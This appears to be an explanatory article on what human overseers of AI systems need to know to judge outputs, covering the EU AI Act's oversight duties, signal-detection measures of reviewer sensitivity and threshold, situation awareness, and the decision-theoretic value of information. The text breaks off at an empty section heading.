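# What human overseers need to know from AI systems, and how they use it to judge outputs

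## What an overseer does and how information reaches them

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it creates a risk. Employers, banks, hospitals and public authorities use AI systems to sort job applications, approve credit, read medical images and decide who qualifies for benefits. These systems make mistakes, some of them serious, and oversight is meant to let a person catch them before they cause harm. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, though the practice is much older than the law.

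An *overseer* is a person an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system and intervene when its behaviour or output creates a risk. *Output* is anything the system produces for review, such as a prediction, a recommendation, a text, a piece of code or an action. Overseers judge outputs by *cues*, pieces of information that bear on whether an output is wrong or risky. Examples include a low confidence score and a line in a patient's file that contradicts the system's diagnosis.

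Much of the thinking on human oversight began with industrial plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the human operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. People cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, and operators who have to log readings can write the numbers down without noticing what they are. She called the monitor's task impossible where the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough. This argument weakens once the operator has information that the computer lacks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: causal power (the ability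 to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the risk and the remedy), self-control (the ability to pay attention and carry out decisions), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) summarises a week-long seminar on the subject at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, attended by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's main result into a full framework.

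### Overseer and user

A user works with a system to get a task done, while an overseer watches for the risks that come with its use. Langer and colleagues class patients who talk to a mental-health chatbot as users, not oversight personnel. At work, one person often fills both roles. A radiologist, for example, may use a diagnostic tool to read scans, override it when it is wrong, and report patterns of error to the people who maintain it. In other settings, oversight is the person's only role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of people who take the job: domain experts, who have the background to judge an output's accuracy, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

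A person who holds both roles can face conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues imagine a human-resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the system's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who appear less qualified, the manager cannot do both jobs fully, and the oversight is likely to suffer.

The roles are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In one case that Gaube and colleagues discuss, a person wearing an automated insulin pump oversees it in real time. Several times an hour, they compare the recommended doses with their recent meals and how they feel. This person is a patient at home, much like the chatbot user, so it is not obvious why the pump wearer should count as an overseer and the chatbot user should not.

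### The oversight loop

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, and intervene. Their main medical example is reading head CT scans.

A patient in the emergency department has a head scan after a fall. An AI tool checks the images for bleeding inside the skull. It moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist, highlights the suspect region and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist then reads the images herself and signs the report. She uses the tool to help make the diagnosis, and she also oversees it by checking for its errors.

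When she monitors, she compares the tool's result with the images, the patient's history, earlier scans and what she knows about the tool's weaknesses. If the result looks wrong, she assesses the risk by asking how likely an error is and what its consequences would be. A missed bleed can delay surgery, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. She then decides whether to accept the result, override it, look again or ask a colleague. She intervenes by carrying out that decision, for instance by rewriting the report or alerting the neurosurgeons. Her action changes the situation she is monitoring, so the loop starts again.

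Other overseers follow the same process more slowly. A clinical safety officer looks at error patterns over weeks or months and may find that the tool's performance has drifted, which no single scan would reveal. The remedy at this level is to retrain the model, change the interface, or suspend the tool for some kinds of patient. Regulators and compliance officers check the system against legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues call the radiologist's work real-time oversight, the safety officer's systemic oversight, and the regulators' and compliance officers' compliance oversight. A radiologist who sees a fault she cannot fix can pass it up to the people who can.

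To intervene, an overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act. An action that would help must also be available in time and without unacceptable drawbacks. For example, a radiologist's authority to call for a second opinion is of little use at three in the morning if nobody else is on shift.

The framework is a way of organising the work, and there is still little evidence for it. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that responsibility would be unclear between two official overseers. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

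### Three conditions for monitoring

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if relevant cues are available and the overseer detects and correctly interprets them. A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong decision.

Suppose that the patient with the head injury had brain surgery a month earlier. Post-operative changes are one of the conditions that can make such tools less accurate. The tool misses a small new bleed near the surgical site, reporting a low probability and not flagging the scan. The radiologist still has the images, but the bleed is faint and she has many scans waiting.

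*The information is not available.* The referral form does not mention the operation, and the interface does not show that the tool is less reliable on such scans, so she has no reason to treat this result differently from the hundred clear results before it. Sometimes a technical fault stops a scan from reaching the server that runs the tool. If the worklist does not distinguish "analysed and clear" from "not analysed", she will take the missing result for a negative one. Cues can also arrive too late, or be spread across several systems that nobody has time to open.

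*The information is available, but she does not detect it.* The interface now includes a notice that the tool is less reliable on post-operative scans, but it is in small type in a side panel. The phone rings while she is viewing the scan, and she never reads the notice. Badly designed displays, short viewing times, tiredness and lack of training can all cause an overseer to miss a cue. False alarms can too, because a radiologist who has dismissed a long run of useless flags may stop looking at flags closely.

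*She detects the information but interprets it wrongly.* She reads the notice and takes "lower reliability" to mean that the tool raises more false alarms after surgery, so she still finds a clear result reassuring, perhaps more so than usual. In fact the tool also misses more bleeds in these patients. Readers can misinterpret scores too. If a tool's probabilities do not match how often it is right, a reader who takes them at face value will give them too much or too little weight.

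In all three versions the patient goes home with an untreated bleed. Someone who looks only at the outcome would conclude each time that the radiologist missed it, but the fixes have little in common. When information is missing, such as an operation omitted from the referral form, training the radiologist would not help, and the fix is better links to patient records or a visible mark on scans that the tool did not analyse. When the radiologist overlooks a cue, the fix is a better display and fewer interruptions. When the radiologist misreads it, the fix is training, clearer wording and feedback on past cases.

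The success rates for these conditions also multiply, so the share of errors caught is lower than any single rate. If nine in ten of a tool's errors leave a cue within reach, and overseers notice eight in ten of those cues and correctly read eight in ten of the ones they notice, they catch about 58% of the errors.

### Why receiving outputs is not oversight

A reviewer who approves every output delays the outputs but doesn't change them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs off on the decision. It defines oversight as meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions.

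The briefing's example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, a police force in England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

Sometimes a reviewer examines an output and disagrees with it but still changes nothing. Sterz and colleagues insist that overseers need causal power, because someone who can only observe cannot prevent harm. They also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or the option to object in a workplace that disregards objections by default. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, whose algorithm standardised school grades in 2020 and left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change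 how the algorithm was applied.

An approval rate by itself is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping. If 95% of a system's outputs are right, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them, only five percentage points fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. Officers in Durham might have followed the tool often because it was often right. Telling a careful reviewer from an idle one requires knowing which outputs were wrong and what the reviewer did with them.

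### Counting an overseer's errors

Each output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible results.

| | Overseer rejects it | Overseer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | Hit: a caught error | Miss: *overreliance* |
| **The output is right** | False alarm: *underreliance* | Correct acceptance |

Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, as when a radiologist signs off on a tool's clear result for a patient who has a bleed. Underreliance means rejecting correct outputs, as when she dismisses a bleed that the tool correctly flagged.

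*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It can lead to overreliance, and it is more likely when a system nearly always works. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell markedly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. But a missed error doesn't prove automation bias, because the overseer may have had little evidence against the suggestion. The radiologist who never learned of the operation had only a faint shadow on the scan.

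Filling in the table requires someone to establish which outputs were wrong. Later scans may show whether a patient had a haemorrhage, but people disagree about what fairness requires. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend this way of counting to unfair outputs and note that it first needs a standard of what counts as unfair.

They borrow it from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Imagine that every output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs leave more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, so some right outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The reviewer rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion. That level is the *threshold*. How far apart the two groups lie is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, in other words how well the reviewer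 tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their general readiness to reject. The usual measure of sensitivity is d' (read "d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A reviewer who rejects at random has a d' of zero.

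Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 95 of the 950 right ones, for a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Reviewer B rejects 45 of the wrong outputs and 190 of the right ones, for a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20.

- Reviewer A: d' = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- Reviewer B: d' = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12

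B catches more errors than A because B rejects outputs more readily, but B is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A manager who counted only caught errors would mistakenly call B the better reviewer. The criterion c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] measures the threshold for rejection, and is about +0.22 for A and −0.22 for B. With hits and false alarms counted this way, a lower value means that a reviewer needs less suspicion to reject an output.

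| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | Right outputs rejected (of 950) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 40 | 95 | 895 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Reviewer B | 45 | 190 | 805 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 950 | no value | no value |

The reviewer who approves everything makes the most correct decisions, because errors are rare and the table counts a missed error and a needless rejection equally. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of an overseer when most outputs are right. The formulas can't be computed for the reviewer who approves everything, because z is undefined at a rate of zero.

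Whether A or B has the better threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Compared with A, B catches five more errors but rejects 95 more correct outputs, or 19 needless rejections for each extra catch. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if a rejection means a second look at a scan and a miss means an untreated bleed, but it would be absurd for a tool that suggests email subject lines.

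The best threshold for accepting advice also depends on the relative skill of the person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models someone who can answer a case alone and then takes or refuses the AI's advice. When the two are about equally accurate, a neutral threshold works best, and when the AI is more accurate, taking more of its advice improves the result. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person tells good advice from bad with a sensitivity (d') of 1. The model's formula then gives an accuracy of about 86.5% with a neutral threshold, which is worse than the 90% from taking all the advice, and about 90.5% with the best possible threshold. This person's review can therefore add only about half a percentage point to the AI's accuracy, and adding more would require higher sensitivity.

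An interface can shift the threshold without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. A control group worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, with or without further material, and one group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But every group that saw a recommendation needed less evidence than the control group before saying that the theme was present. The threshold of the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group's. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

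The participants were lay people solving word puzzles over 20 trials. Their threshold for saying yes to a theme is not quite the same as a threshold for rejecting an AI's output. The shifts were modest, between 0.19 and 0.34 on the scale of c, compared with a baseline of 1.16 that was already cautious. Even so, an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

The distinction between sensitivity and threshold also helps predict how extra information will affect an overseer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are themselves language models, describes two ways a long record of a system's working could mislead them. A convincing record might make errors harder to recognise, which would lower sensitivity. Or it might give overseers more claims to doubt, so that they reject good work more often even though they can tell good from bad as well as before. More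 training in spotting errors would be a sensible response to lower sensitivity, but it would do little to correct a shifted threshold.

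## What an overseer has to be told

An overseer who has no information that distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones has a sensitivity of zero, however careful they are. Four kinds of information can raise it: standing knowledge of the system, the facts of the case, patterns over many cases, and the interventions open to the overseer. Different people hold these kinds of information and pass them on by different routes, so an organisation can supply one well without noticing that another is missing. Gaube and colleagues say overseers should be aware of all four, but they list as an open problem how to choose signals and show them to people in different roles.

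### Standing knowledge of the system

Before the first case arrives, an overseer can learn what the system is for, how accurate it is, what errors it tends to make, and which conditions differ from those in its training data. The *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, knows most of this because it ran the tests. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, knows other things, for instance that its hospital sees an unusual number of patients who have just had brain surgery. The overseer learns all this from manuals, training sessions and colleagues' warnings.

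An overseer who doesn't know how a system fails will trust all of its outputs equally. For example, a hiring tool might misread CVs laid out in two columns and drop half of the work history. A recruiter who knows this will read a low-scoring applicant's CV if it has two columns, while one who doesn't will assume the score reflects the applicant's experience.

Sometimes the provider lacks the knowledge too. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that incorporates another company's general-purpose language model. The system extracts the contents of CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant against the job, and draws up a shortlist for the recruiter. The company that sells the system is legally responsible for all of it, but may not be able to get the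 technical details it needs from the model's maker. In that case, the recruiter has little information for judging the shortlist, and a better manual would not help, because no one involved both has the missing details and is willing to share them.

### The facts of the case

For any single output, the overseer may need the input, the output itself, the system's confidence, its reasons and its sources. The system has most of these when it produces the output, and the interface determines whether the overseer sees them. Other facts are in records that the system never reads.

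Overseers also need to see the system's input, which is easy to overlook. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose sensor fails and records the patient's blood values wrongly, so the software proposes an unsuitable dose. The software's calculation may be sound, so a doctor who sees only the dose, or the dose and an explanation of how it was calculated, has no reason to object. The doctor also needs to see the sensor reading and something to compare it with, such as readings from the previous hours.

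When overseers lack facts about a case, then, the errors they miss are the plausible ones. They can spot an absurd dose without knowing the patient's details, but they need those details to notice a wrong dose that would be right for a slightly different patient.

### Patterns over many cases

An individual reviewer usually sees too few cases to notice that a system's error rate has drifted upwards. Suppose a tool for reading head scans used to miss 5% of bleeds and now misses 10%. A radiologist who reads 20 scans with bleeds in a month should expect one miss at the old rate and two at the new one. But at the old rate she would still see two or more misses in about one month out of four, by chance alone:

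1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

She can therefore learn almost nothing from two misses in a month. A hospital group that pools 400 such scans would expect 20 misses at the old rate, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. At the new rate it would see about 40, far too many to attribute to chance.

The deployer holds this information in its logs, and the provider may hold more of it if several customers report their errors. Dashboards and periodic audits can bring it to the overseer. Someone also has to match the logs with later scans or diagnoses to find out which reports were wrong. Otherwise, each reviewer corrects the errors they catch, sees them as isolated, and keeps trusting a tool that has become worse. A later section covers the separate difficulties with error rates for particular groups of people.

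### The interventions and their consequences

Overseers also have to know what they are allowed to do and what will happen if they do it. The deployer decides who may override an output or suspend a system, and the provider knows what a stop command does to the machinery. Overseers learn both through procedures, drills and the on-screen controls.

An overseer who lacks this knowledge may recognise an error but leave it alone, or make matters worse. Stopping an insulin pump that proposes too high a dose prevents an overdose, but it can endanger the patient by leaving them without insulin. An override can also do less than the overseer expects. A benefits officer who reverses a refusal on screen may not know that a separate program has already sent the refusal letter and stopped the payments.

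Gaube and colleagues suggest giving overseers clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene, and tools that simulate the consequences of inaccurate output across a larger number of cases. A clinical safety officer could use such a simulation to estimate how many patients would wait longer for a diagnosis if the hospital switched the AI system off for a week.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Paragraph 4 of Article 14, in the European Commission's online text, sets out what a provider must enable overseers of a high-risk system to do. Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must contain. Together they address all four kinds of information, some more fully than others.

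| Information | Article 14(4): overseers must be able to | Article 13(3): instructions must include | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing knowledge | (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations | purpose, tested accuracy, known circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks | how the deployer passes this on to the overseer |
| Facts of the case | (c) interpret the output correctly | where applicable, help with interpreting outputs and the system's means of explaining them | which facts must accompany each output |
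| Patterns over many cases | (a) monitor operation and detect anomalies | where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | how often anyone must work out error rates, and who tells the overseer |
| Interventions | (d) disregard, override or reverse an output; (e) stop the system safely | the human oversight measures | what the overseer must know about the consequences |

Point (b) of Article 14(4) does not fit the list, because it concerns the overseer rather than the system. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a weak requirement because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

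Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Other paragraphs require the deployer to monitor the system according to the instructions and, in most cases, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend the system's use. An overseer who finds such a risk therefore needs to know whom to tell.

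The instructions for use go to the deployer, and the Act does not require the overseer to read them. The accuracy figure in them comes from the provider's own testing, so it may be wrong for the patients or applicants whose cases a particular overseer reviews. The instructions must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". Article 14 sets no minimum time per case or minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch. It prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

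There is a case for leaving so much open, because the same article covers exam marking, border control and pacemakers, and a list of mandatory screen contents that suited one use would burden another. But someone still has to decide the details. Punzi and colleagues complain that the Act gives providers limited operational guidance, and the EDPS warns that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed duties.

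None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private firm that buys a hiring tool in 2026 and keeps it largely unchanged may therefore never have to give its recruiters what Article 14 describes.

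The amendment also softened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) on training overseers still applies.

There is little official guidance on oversight itself. Under the amended Act, the Commission is to write guidelines on provisions including Articles 13, 14 and 26. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the draft published on 19 May 2026 deals instead with which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also makes clear that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. AESIA's guide goes through Article 14 point by point but is not binding. In December 2025,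 it described the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development.

Public bodies and some private deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must include human oversight measures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has issued a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The template may lead more deployers to write down how their oversight works, but it covers the deployer's plan, not what the overseer sees on screen.

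### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Human-factors research describes in more detail what a person in charge of a machine needs to know. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a radiologist perceives the tool's low score and the surgical scar on the scan. She understands that the score means little for a patient with such a scar, and she projects that if the patient goes home tonight, a small bleed may grow before anyone looks again.

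Each level depends on the one before, and the lowest, perception, seems to fail most often. Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified errors from incident reports and attributed about three quarters of them to perception. Pilots and controllers mostly went wrong because they lacked information or failed to notice it. Projection errors were rare, but a person who never perceives a problem can't go on to mispredict how it will develop.

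*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) used the three levels to specify a display for a software agent, a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. One example is a program that plans routes for a group of drones. At level 1 the agent shows its goal, its current state and its plan. At level 2 it shows its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. At level 3 it shows the outcome it predicts, how uncertain that prediction is, and how likely the plan is to fail. Of the four kinds of information, the model covers the facts of the case in the most detail, and its third level adds a forecast of consequences, which Article 14 omits.

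Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants directed a group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a fallback, which was sometimes better. Participants used displays showing level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. With more levels shown, they more often accepted the recommended plan when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The added information therefore made them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just more or less willing to accept them. They took no longer, and their workload did not rise measurably.

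This is encouraging, but the participants made one decision at a time, using a display that researchers had designed around that decision. The experiment also can't show which part of the added material caused the effect, because each version contained everything in the one before.

### Teaching people where a system fails

If standing knowledge matters, people who know where a system tends to fail should oversee it better. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*. They use the term *error boundary* for the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. Their participants played a game in which an AI judged whether objects on a production line were defective. Players could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or do the work themselves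 and earn nothing.

The AI was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted everything could expect to earn exactly nothing:

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0

A player who knew the error boundary perfectly would accept the 80 right answers in every 100 and earn $3.20. All the profit in the game therefore came from knowing when the AI was wrong. Nobody told the players the boundary, so they had to work it out from feedback after each round.

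Players did better when a short rule described the AI's errors, for example that it fails on objects of one shape and colour, than when the rule had several parts. They did worse when the AI failed on only some of the objects that fitted the rule, and when the objects had more features to keep track of. So two systems with the same accuracy figure in their manuals can differ a good deal in how easy they are to oversee.

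What people have learned about a system can also become outdated. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the person and the AI together perform worse, if the new version fails where the old one was reliable and the person still trusts it there. An overseer therefore needs to be told what an update changed, not only that accuracy has improved.

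For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI assistant for grading prostate cancer. The pathologists asked for what they would want to know about a colleague before relying on that colleague's opinion: known strengths and weaknesses, what the developers had optimised the tool for, and whether it leaned towards severe or mild grades in borderline cases. Explanations of individual results did not answer these questions. The study did not test training or measure whether the pathologists caught more errors.

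*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) provides direct evidence that telling people how an AI behaves helps. Participants were given short statements about how an AI performed on particular kinds of input. The study had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The descriptions could raise the combined accuracy of the person and the AI by helping people recognise more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was better than they were. The benefit varied by task. A description also helps only if the person can tell that a case is of the type described, and it can cover only failures that someone has already found.

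People who try overseeing an AI ask for this kind of knowledge. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which leaves less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or to concentrate on borderline cases. They named four needs, one of which was insight into the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions. The groups were small and the workshops recorded preferences, so they can't establish that the preferred approaches catch more errors.

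### When showing more does not help

Showing overseers more information is not always better, according to four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model that used either two features or eight. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how much it added for each bathroom, each square foot and so on.

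People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they had understood it. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were less likely to correct a large mistake than people who could not see its workings. In the test case, the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added a large sum for each bathroom, and the people who saw its workings had that sum on their screens.

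The researchers suspected that information overload made people who were busy with the figures pay less attention to an apartment's unusual combination of features. In the last experiment, they added a message that pointed out this combination. With the message, people corrected the model more, and those who saw its workings no longer did worse than those who did not.

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), by Wright, Chen and colleagues, reports a similar case. Participants supervised a convoy of vehicles while an agent proposed route changes, some of them wrong. They were less complacent when they could see the agent's reasoning, but became complacent again when they were given more information that was harder to interpret.

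These results are compatible with those of Cabrera and colleagues. An overseer who reads "often wrong on this kind of image" gets a conclusion that somebody else has drawn from many cases, whereas an overseer who sees a table of weights has to work out within seconds that they lead to a wrong answer for this apartment. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments compared the two kinds of information on the same task. The apartment study also used lay people, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the bathrooms.

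If this reading is right, overseers should not get all four kinds of information at once. They can learn the system's limits and how they can intervene before they start, and see error rates when those change. During a case, the screen can mainly show the input, the output and anything that makes the case different from those the system handles well.

Flags that direct attention in this way can also lead an overseer to miss errors. Suppose an overseer has four hours to review 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. Dividing the time evenly allows about 14 seconds for each. If a flag marks 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, an overseer who reviews only the 135 flagged outputs can spend nearly two minutes on each, but will miss the ten wrong outputs that weren't flagged.

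## What new information is worth to someone who already has evidence

An overseer with a few seconds per output can look at very little, so it helps to know which information could improve their decisions. In decision theory, the value of information is the difference between the best result a person could expect with it and the best they could expect without it.

### The price of a forecast

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, illustrate the calculation with an umbrella. They assign a payoff to each combination of choice and weather:

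| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 0 | −50 |
| Leave it at home | −100 | 0 |

Suppose the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected payoff of 0.7 × −50 = −35, and leaving it has an expected payoff of 0.3 × −100 = −30, so the better choice is to leave it. With a perfect forecast, a person always chooses correctly and gets 0. The forecast is therefore worth 30. In general, for a *signal* V, meaning any piece of information that bears on the decision:

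value of V = R(V) − R(no signal)

R is the best expected payoff that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets.

An imperfect forecast is worth less. If it is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days, a person who follows it carries the umbrella needlessly on 14% of all days and gets wet on 6%. Their expected payoff is −13, so the forecast is worth 17.

Information has value only if it can change a decision. If taking an umbrella is better only when the chance of rain is above one in three, a forecast that always puts the chance between 28% and 32% is worth nothing, even if it is accurate, because the best choice is always to leave the umbrella at home. In the same way, an overseer gains nothing from a confidence score that never drops low enough to make them reject an output.

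For someone who already has evidence, the relevant quantity is the *complementary value* of the signal, which is what it adds to the decisions D that the person already makes:

complementary value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

A second copy of the perfect forecast has a complementary value of 0 − 0 = 0. For someone who already follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, a second, independent forecast of the same accuracy raises the expected payoff from −13 to −12.2. The second forecast is therefore worth 0.8 to them, compared with 17 to someone who has no forecast. It changes their decision only when the first forecast is for rain and the second is for a dry day. On those days the chance of rain is back at 30%, close to the point where both choices have the same expected payoff, so changing the decision gains them little.

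Researchers can rarely list everything a person knows, so Guo and colleagues use the person's decisions as a stand-in, reasoning that any information people use will show up as variation in what they decide. R(D) is therefore the payoff an ideal decision-maker could get by seeing only the person's decisions and knowing how such decisions have turned out before, rather than the payoff the person actually gets. An estate agent who always guesses 10% too high loses nothing on this measure, because the ideal decision-maker would correct for the overestimate.

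### Signals that are worth more together

New information can also be worth more to someone who already has evidence than to someone who has none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't.

Out of 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The doctor flags 70 of them, along with 999 healthy patients, so a patient the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill (70 out of 1,069). If the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's, both of them flag 49 of the ill patients and only about 10 of the healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

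If doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to be ill, neither flag alone would lead to treatment, so each alone is worth nothing. Together they lead to treatment for 49 ill patients and about 10 healthy ones. But this assumes that the doctor and the AI make errors independently. If the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, a second flag leaves the chance of illness at 6.5%.

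Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a signal's complementary value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards. So a hospital can't tell from an AI's test scores how much the AI would add to what its doctors already know. A new version might score higher only because it has become better at spotting what the doctors already see.

### Estimating complementary value from past cases

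To estimate complementary value, Guo and colleagues need records of past cases that include the signal, the person's decision and the true outcome. The procedure works as follows:

1. Train a statistical model to predict the outcome from the person's decision alone.
2. Train a second model to predict it from the decision and the signal together.
3. For each case, turn each model's prediction into the decision with the best expected payoff.
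4. Score both decisions against what actually happened.
5. Average the difference between the scores over all cases.

The models have to predict well on cases they were not trained on. Their probabilities also have to match how often the outcome occurs, because step 3 uses them without adjustment.

The researchers applied this to chest X-rays, treating blood test results as the truth about whether a patient had heart problems. All five AI models they tried provided information that the radiologists' reports did not, worth at least 20% of the total available value. The reports also provided information that each model did not. But a rule-based program had first reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". This discarded much of what the radiologists wrote, so the AI probably adds less to the full reports than these results suggest.

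The estimated value of a signal also depends on the statistical model used. The researchers estimated the value of the X-ray images themselves with three kinds of model and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. The highest estimate is over 40% above the lowest, so small differences between the estimated values of two signals may mean little.

People may also disagree about the payoffs. One doctor may consider a missed heart problem twice as bad as a false alarm, and another ten times as bad. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison across a family of payoffs. One of the five AI models performed best under all of them, so a hospital could prefer it without first settling how to weigh the two errors.

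### An experiment with house prices

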